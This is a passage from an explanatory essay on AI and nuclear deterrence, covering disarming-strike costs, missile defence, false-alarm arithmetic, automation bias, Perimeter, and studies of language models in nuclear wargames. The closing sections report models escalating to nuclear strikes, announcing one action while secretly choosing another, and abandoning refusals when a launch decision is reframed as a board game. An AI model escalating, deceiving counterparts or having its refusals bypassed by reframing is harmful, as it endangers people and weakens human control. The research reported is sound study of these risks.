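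Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also wrote the longer essay signed pimpale, thinks AI could reverse this ratio. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do: strike before the rival can launch on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop the missiles that survive, and overcome the nuclear taboo. Pimpale argues that the main obstacle has been cost rather than physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth for a country with a large lead in AI, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

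The longer essay describes a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, in which AI has kept improving at its recent pace and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. AI can do most programming and routine office work, but the forecast doesn't require superintelligence or better robots. The leading country could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Pimpale thinks missile defence would still be implausible against an intact arsenal but could work against a few dozen surviving warheads.

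The argument depends on how far costs would fall. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on overheads such as legal and financial work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on producing and launching the rockets. If AI made all the research and overheads free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Some of that cut is plausible, because the price of components includes a lot of engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, but its parts may cost only a few thousand. However, technicians still have to weld, assemble and test the hardware.

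The same limit applies to ground-based interceptors. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of each from $70 million to about $3 million, but each now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour. With the silo included, the cost falls less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. Pimpale suggests storing several interceptors together to share the cost of a silo.

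Pimpale assumes many more interceptors in the orbital layer than the budget office does, but also assumes each one costs so much less that the layer's total cost is far lower.

| | Congressional Budget Office | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit to meet ten missiles fired together | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Cost of each | $22 million | About $200,000, including launch |
| Cost of the first constellation | About $172 billion | About $20 billion |

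Pimpale's price per interceptor is about a hundred times lower, a far larger saving than the tenfold one in the 2026 article. But a tenfold saving on the budget office's smaller constellation would also bring its initial cost down to about $17 billion, so the total is more plausible than the price per interceptor. Cheaper launches would save little, because launch is less than 5 percent of the budget office's figure. Both constellations would also need constant replacement. The budget office expects each satellite to last about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000.

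Even with these savings, orbital interceptors would still cost more than the missiles they stop if those missiles were launched together from one place. By Pimpale's own figures, each extra missile in the salvo requires 10,000 more interceptors, which cost $2 billion. A country with an intact arsenal could therefore overwhelm the interceptors by building more missiles. Missiles fired a minute apart, as from a submarine, would be somewhat easier to stop, because new interceptors would keep moving into range. The plan works mainly if the first strike has already destroyed almost the whole arsenal, so it still depends on finding the submarines and mobile launchers.

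Earlier calculations of this kind have gone wrong because of a single assumption. In 1990, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that orbital interceptors would be cost-effective against the SS-18. They allowed about 600 seconds for the interception, which included the time the missile takes to release its warheads. Lair and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. A defence that must hit the missile while its engines are burning, and that takes 45 seconds to release an interceptor, needs about seven times as many interceptors against a small launch area.

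### Countermeasures, testing and confidence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to give any state a reliable disarming strike soon. Their first reason is that rivals will respond, often with simple measures. A state can add decoys, fire many missiles at once, attack from unexpected directions or use weapons that don't follow a ballistic path. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which no missile defence could stop. Winter-Levy says most experts think the side firing the missiles still has the advantage over missile defence, and recommends the physicist Laura Grego's work on how the contest between the two might develop.

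They also doubt that an attacker could ever test the whole operation. A navy can practise following one submarine, and engineers can fire an interceptor at a dummy warhead, but nobody can rehearse an attack on every part of a rival's arsenal while the rival uses its real countermeasures. Without any full trials, a planner could not observe the 59 successes in a row needed to be 95 percent confident that the operation works at least 95 percent of the time.

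A leader would still have to order the attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not risk the country on it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that AI could also improve military deception, in which case better analysis would not necessarily bring more certainty.

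This is a strong argument against a deliberate attack in calm times, but it is weaker in a crisis, because a leader who expects to be attacked needs less confidence to strike first. It also does not fully answer Pimpale's suggestion that a state with an open and obvious advantage could win concessions without fighting. Even if an untested defence does not persuade its owner to start a nuclear war, it could make the owner bolder in a dispute and the rival more anxious.

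### How fast each side can move

Pimpale accepts that countermeasures exist, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could open a dangerous gap. They disagree about speed. In Winter-Levy's account, a rival is vulnerable if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the rival can adapt, even if this lasts only a few years. Pimpale expects the leading state to stay ahead because its AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can devise the next.

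The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between them. It treats a nuclear deterrent as something that gives a state time to make its forces safer. It expects China to succeed because China has its own AI industry. Russia largely lacks one, so it would gain time but might be unable to use it. Smaller nuclear states would be the most exposed. The essay doubts that a first strike or a missile defence would be enough alone, but thinks the two could plausibly work in combination.

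The capabilities needed for a disarming strike would advance at very different speeds. Better software for analysing existing intelligence could arrive quickly, and Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice. A constellation of interceptors takes longer because it needs factories and launches, and everyone can see it. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the defences. Golden Dome is scheduled to take ten years from Trump's order to completion.

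Some responses are faster than that, such as loading more warheads onto Russia's submarines, which could be done within months. This would strain a midcourse or terminal defence, which has to stop each warhead separately, but would do little against a boost-phase defence, which destroys a missile with all its warheads attached. Countermeasures to a boost-phase defence, such as more missiles or faster-burning ones, would take years, so Russia might need about as long to deploy them as the other side needs to build the defence.

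Over the next decade, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case when the target is a large nuclear power with its own AI industry. The attacker needs every part of the plan to work at once, so the slowest and most visible part limits how fast it can move and gives the rival time to respond. The case is weaker for a country with few missiles and little AI of its own. It would also weaken for everyone if AI began to speed up manufacturing as much as it speeds up design. Pimpale names mass production as the main technical uncertainty because much of the knowledge it requires comes from factory experience. The flight tests in 2027 should give the first good evidence of whether companies can build working orbital interceptors, but they won't show whether companies can build thousands of them cheaply.

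## Warning, command and the time left to decide

An attacker that could destroy every silo would gain little if the silos were already empty when its warheads arrived. The government under attack has at most half an hour to detect the attack, decide that it is real and launch its missiles. AI could give leaders more or less of that time to think, even if a person always makes the final decision.

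### From launch to order

A missile fired from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine stationed nearby takes about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. A missile from a submarine very close to its target might take only 10 minutes.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the American system through such an attack. Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign. Officers would then seek confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor, such as ground-based radar. Officials would hold a series of conferences over secure lines to assess the data, coordinate a response and send out any orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders would describe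 the attack to the president and explain the options.

To order a strike, the American president would prove their identity with codes from a card and choose an option. The defence secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, according to Brookings (2020). Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, would then send the order to the crews, who make their own checks before launching. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

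According to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service, these steps would leave the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose one. In a hypothetical case, detection and assessment would take 8 minutes, setting up the conference 4, and verifying the order, sending it and launching another 8.

| Flight time of the incoming missile | Time left to decide | Time left if AI halves detection and assessment |
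|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 15 minutes | None (5 minutes too late) | None (1 minute too late) |
| 10 minutes | None (10 minutes too late) | None (6 minutes too late) |

Faster software would help a good deal against missiles launched from far away, but it could not save missiles in silos from an attack by a nearby submarine unless the government also skipped steps or decided in advance.

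### Launch on warning

Hays distinguishes three ways to respond to a large attack: fire once the warning is unambiguous, fire after the first warheads explode, or ride out the whole attack and then choose a response. The first is called launch on warning. Hays calls the second "launch under attack", but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) uses that term for firing before the enemy's warheads land. American plans include elements of all three, and the government is deliberately vague about which it would follow.

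Launch on warning appeals most to a state that expects to lose its missiles if it waits. If half of the American submarine warheads were at sea, about 485 would survive an attack that destroyed every silo, so a president could wait and still retaliate. China would have only 36 submarine warheads left if half of its were at sea, plus whatever survived on land. Chinese leaders therefore have more reason to fire their silo missiles early, especially if they think a rival can track their submarines and mobile launchers.

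A government may also feel pressure to fire quickly if it has plenty of surviving weapons but fears losing the means to give them orders. IDA, an American defence research institute, lists this among the cases in which firing promptly could help. Others include when it could destroy enemy weapons before their owner can use them, or restore deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike. IDA adds that a president can always wait, although waiting might sometimes leave the country worse off.

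Critics would prefer to give up the option of a fast launch. They argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would necessarily have time for better information (Congressional Research Service, 2021). They also point out that the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. In 1979, a training tape caused an alarm at the North American air defence command, and officers held a threat conference before they recognised the mistake.

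### What an alarm is worth

An accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Let d be the chance that the system detects a real attack, f the chance that it gives an alarm when there is none, and p the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is

P(attack, given an alarm) = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

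Suppose a warning system makes one judgement a day. It detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then only 9 percent. If AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, that probability rises to 91 percent. But a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to almost 4 percent a year, which is high for peacetime. If the daily risk is 1 in 10 million, the probability that an alarm from the improved system is real is about 1 percent.

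| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, if f is 1 in 1,000 | Alarm is real, if f is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (peacetime) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (high tension) | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 99.9% |

Officers should therefore dismiss almost any single alarm in peacetime. In a severe crisis, they should take alarms from even the worse system seriously, although about one in eleven would still be false. The share of false alarms might be higher, because forces behave unusually during a crisis and give the sensors more to misread.

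The more a state would lose by waiting, the less certain its leader needs to be of an attack before firing. If firing at a false alarm does C units of harm, and firing rather than waiting prevents B units when the attack is real, launching on warning makes sense only when the probability of an attack exceeds C / (B + C). Suppose C is 1,000. B might be 500 for a state that would lose most of its deterrent by waiting, which puts the threshold at 67 percent, but only 10 for a state with secure submarines, which puts it at 99 percent. If an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real, the first state would fire and the second would wait.

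A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. If two such sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and officers act only when both give an alarm, the combined rate falls to 1 in a million. Under high tension, a double alarm is then 99 percent likely to be real. But if the same AI program processes both sets of data, and once in 10,000 judgements it makes an error that affects both, the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 50 percent. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems with different algorithms and training data, as it already requires two kinds of sensor.

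Nobody can easily check such low error rates. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 judgements, engineers would need about 300,000 judgements without one, which would take about 820 years at one judgement a day. Simulations are faster, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that developers would have to train such a program on simulated attacks anyway, because there are so few real ones. But a simulation can include only the malfunctions its designers think of.

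### Petrov and automation bias

In 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because, as Depp and Scharre explain, the number of missiles was suspiciously low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction.

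His reasoning fits the formula. Suppose that after an alarm, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of a real attack. If a real attack would look this small only 1 time in 100, but a malfunction would look this small half the time, the small number of missiles divides those odds by 50. The probability of an attack falls from 91 to 17 percent before the officer considers the radars.

Engineers could teach a program this particular rule, but the next false alarm may call for knowledge that nobody thought to include. Controllability would not solve this problem, because a program instructed to pass on every detection would have passed on this one. Even so, Petrov's judgement may not have been the only thing that prevented a war in 1983, since his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi says nuclear states have since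 worked hard to ensure that no single person is in Petrov's position.

A future Petrov might also be less sceptical because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and stop looking for its mistakes. Depp and Scharre give the example of the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People were involved in both decisions, but they did not fully understand the highly automated systems they were operating.

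Better software can therefore make the whole system worse, especially if the improvement is modest and operators trust it more than they should. Suppose operators catch 90 percent of false alarms. A new program halves the number of false alarms, but operators trust it so much that they now catch only 50 percent of them. Two and a half times as many false alarms then get through as before. If the program had cut false alarms a hundredfold, only a twentieth as many would get through as before, even with the same loss of vigilance.

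*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that this danger will be greatest early on, when people overestimate a new technology. Later they may trust it too little. The aim is for trust to match performance, but that is hard to achieve with a system that has never operated during the event it was built to detect.

### Less time, with people still in charge

An opponent can shorten the time to decide without putting a machine in charge. It can move submarines closer or deploy hypersonic weapons, which Hays says could leave only minutes of warning. Better AI for planning strikes could add to the time pressure by letting the opponent prepare an attack with fewer visible signs.

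Conventional war may also become faster. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that AI systems generated thousands of solutions to battle management problems in recent experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning or by giving commanders advance authority to launch them.

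The article also gives a reason for doubt. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that most American nuclear command systems also support conventional operations. Hays gives the example of the AEHF communications satellites, which meet the standards for nuclear use but mostly carry conventional traffic. An enemy might attack them to slow American conventional forces, and the president might take the loss of contact as the start of a nuclear attack. A faster conventional war would give each government less time to find out what the other intended.

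Leaders may also come to depend on a machine's summary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions how meaningful human control is when decision-makers rely on AI assessments, or when events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. The wording can matter a great deal. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information. The label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong, and a president with eight minutes left to decide is unlikely to ask for the original images.

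In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hays attributes the mistake partly to a highly automated system that left the crew too little time to deliberate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Neither case involved nuclear weapons, and commanders would examine a nuclear warning much more closely, but they would have only minutes to do so.

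### How AI could give leaders more time

Some AI technology could make a mistaken nuclear launch less likely, though most writers on AI and nuclear weapons emphasise the dangers of the same technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes an internet search that found several hundred works since 2022, most of them negative.

The simplest benefit of using AI for early warning is that software may recognise a launch sooner, which would give the president more time to decide. Hays adds that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more people. Vaddi says that analysts may take a few minutes longer than a machine to combine intelligence from different sources, and that "those few minutes matter a lot". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that earlier detection would also leave more room for slow, deliberate reasoning,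 which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from fast, intuitive judgement.

Better data could also stop false alarms from reaching the president. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot the unusual readings that a failing sensor produces. Detecting failing sensors would be especially useful, because technical faults caused several past false alarms.

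AI could also make it safer to wait. It could reroute messages around damaged or jammed links faster than people can, and help a government work out which of its forces had survived an attack. A president who expects to still be able to give orders in an hour has less reason to give them now. Hays recommends putting this kind of resilience ahead of speed.

Nuclear-armed drones are a more doubtful way to make it safe to wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a small nuclear power might gain a more reliable second strike from uncrewed aircraft or submarines that could stay out for months. Depp and Scharre oppose this because armed forces sometimes lose control of drones. In 2011, an American stealth drone ended up in Iran after its operators lost contact with it, and in 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver. A drone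 run by controllable AI would not defect, but it could still lose its radio link or crash in the wrong country.

Armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. They want weapons that work, they test them strictly, and their leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. People also make mistakes when they are tired or badly trained, so the fair comparison is between AI and real officers, some of whom would have reported the 1983 false alarm as an attack.

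The optimistic case is convincing about false alarms but less convincing about decision time. In the earlier illustration, AI gave the president 4 more minutes, but an opponent took away 15 by replacing a 30-minute missile with a 15-minute one. Forces and command systems that can survive an attack give a government hours or days to decide, far more than any warning system can. Better warning may also encourage more states to adopt launch on warning, because they would trust their warning systems more. China seems to be preparing its new silos for launch on warning. It would have fewer false alarms, but each remaining one would be much more dangerous.

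### Perimeter and other fallback arrangements

A government can also relieve time pressure by making sure that retaliation will follow even if its leaders die. The best-known example is Perimeter, or "dead hand", which the Soviet Union reportedly created in the 1980s. According to Depp and Scharre, once someone activates it, its sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear attack. If they detect any, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. Accounts differ on how Perimeter works and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but senior Russian officials described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

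Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case does not have to fire on an uncertain warning, so in this respect the system helps crisis stability. Chris McGuire, a former American official, explains the system differently. He told ChinaTalk that Russia, unlike the United States, has such a system because its leaders are less confident that their forces would carry out an order.

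Both of Perimeter's conditions could be met by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being met in error in peacetime. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. In a major conventional war, attacks on communications might raise the chance of silence from headquarters to one in two, and the chance of both to 1 in 2,000. If both were met in error, only the junior officer could prevent a launch. Perfect obedience would not change these odds, because the system would be doing what its designers intended.

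Other countries rely more on people. American command aircraft can take over if an attack destroys command centres on the ground, and some trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. A captain with such a letter can spend days confirming that the country has been destroyed, because the submarine is safe in the meantime. Hays finds no public evidence of similar orders on American submarines. Some American analysts have proposed a dead hand for the United States in response to faster weapons. Depp and Scharre answer that strengthening the second strike would be safer, and they are right for a country with so many warheads at sea.

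### AI in nuclear command in 2026

In the public record for 2026, AI has a peripheral role in nuclear command. Hays writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to use AI at the critical decision points, though Strategic Command is exploring how it could speed up human decisions. Saltini and colleagues report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernising the command system. He meant using it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, with people keeping the final say. Several nuclear powers have made similar promises of human control ("What a new agreement could limit, and how it could be checked").

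Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. The Air Force wants an AI interface for maintenance data on its ageing Minuteman III missiles. That data is spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help*. The maintenance interface is unlikely to affect a president's decision directly, but the Defense Innovation Unit's technology could shape what information the president sees.

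Less is known about other countries. Saltini and colleagues think China could adopt new technology quickly because its command system is simpler and has little Cold War equipment to replace. The United States has to fit AI into a network of perhaps more than 200 systems. It also has a strict certification process for nuclear command equipment. But Hays warns that new satellite networks may contribute to nuclear warning, and that the military is deploying them faster than it can decide how to certify them.

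The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are independent, periodic checks on whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. Controllable AI would restore part of the first assumption. Reviewers would still need to check the other two, and could do this by planting false alarms in exercises and measuring how many the operators catch and how many minutes they then have left to decide.

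## Experiments with AI advisers and automated nuclear threats

No nuclear crisis has yet shown how leaders would use advice from AI, so the evidence comes from simulations and surveys. Some researchers assign language models the role of leaders. Others ask models for recommendations, measure how people respond to a machine's advice, or test whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a computer would carry it out.

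### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an action and secretly chose their real one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities.

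In 95 percent of the games, at least one side chose an option ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale ranks two threats against cities above a limited strike. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one.

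| Model | Reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline, reaching a limited strike or higher in every game, compared with 17 percent of its games without one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios themselves. Two of the four deadline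 scenarios involved a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, which might have made the models more aggressive even without a deadline.

Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate, chosen by Gemini in the first-strike scenario. In the other two, GPT-5.2 ordered something less extreme, and the game's accident rule raised it to all-out war. An online critique took its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, from this two-to-one ratio. Under the rule, every nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a more extreme one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Controllable AI would prevent only accidents in which the machine departs from its orders.

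### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring favoured the more aggressive player. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted fully only once either side had used a nuclear weapon. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could launch an all-out attack and win before its opponent could retaliate. Real leaders hold back largely because they expect retaliation, and the scoring removed much of that reason.

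The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told both players that hesitating meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". One leader's written personality also included a high tolerance for risk. A model that escalated was therefore at least partly following its instructions.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a test of this explanation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AI players controlled two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even when Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own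 moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the difference from Payne's results may have more than one cause.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length, but contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them.

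These explanations have different implications for controllable AI. If a system escalates because of its training texts, that is a failure of control, and a controllable system would show restraint if its operators wanted it. Better control would not help if the escalation comes from the goal, because the system would be escalating on its owner's behalf. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately, could show which is right.

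### From the wargames of 2024 to newer models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulations with five earlier language models in three scenarios. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight nations, which interacted for 14 turns. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues report in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons.

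*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The personalities assigned to the simulated players had little effect, and a team of pacifists did not behave significantly differently from one of "aggressive sociopaths". A model that responds so little to such descriptions would be a poor tool for predicting how a particular rival leader will react.

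The largest test of newer models is more reassuring about nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what to do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening to use them more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

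Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, which makes the effect of the set-up easier to see. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 20 percent of games that long, if the turns were independent. GPT-5.2 ordered a nuclear strike, or made a threat that Payne ranks even higher, in every deadline game it played. Having more opportunities therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the role, the scoring and the instructions, although Jensen and colleagues also gave their models fewer options.

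Their results still varied with the details of the question. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes took into account, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and for most models the effect was not statistically significant.

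Repeating the same question often changed the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who asked only once would not notice this variation. But the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game with no danger of retaliation, in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them always won. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all of them played when researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The refusals are a weak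 safeguard if calling the decision a game is enough to avoid them. Fully controllable military AI would lack even this safeguard, because it would answer whatever its operators asked.

### Advice that people can reject

Nobody could overrule the simulated leaders in Payne's games, but a real president would more likely use AI as an adviser. Pranay Vaddi, for example, suggested to ChinaTalk that a president could use AI during a nuclear war to learn which targets other weapons had already destroyed. Such an adviser's effect on the outcome depends on whether people reject its bad advice and accept its good advice.

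Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

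In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

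Distrust of an automated system can be as dangerous as too much trust. Kahn and colleagues point out that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that information and shot it down. This is compatible with Hays's view that automation left the crew too little time, since people in a hurry can also ignore a correct reading.

The cadets' results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but they are weak evidence about how a president would behave. Identifying aircraft in a survey is much easier than judging a nuclear warning, and most cadets are decades younger than the people who would advise a president. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alarm. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently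 accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Human judgement about nuclear strikes also varies. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether their models threaten nuclear war more readily than people would.

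An AI adviser that a leader can overrule is safer than a machine in command if the danger is mistaken advice, but it offers less protection when the leader wants to take a risk.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader might also give a machine authority to launch to make a threat more believable. Suppose a state invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war if anyone intervenes. Carrying out that threat against a rival with a secure second strike would be suicidal, and the rival knows this. A machine with orders to fire would launch anyway. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. Automating the launch in this way is an extreme form of the brinkmanship described in "When striking first can pay".

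They tested the idea in Britain with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on. Members of the public each read one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

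| Sample | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts, with automation | Support for NATO action, with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower |

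The wording for the first sample stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis for the later samples because it could have exaggerated the effect. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the first sample showed both effects.

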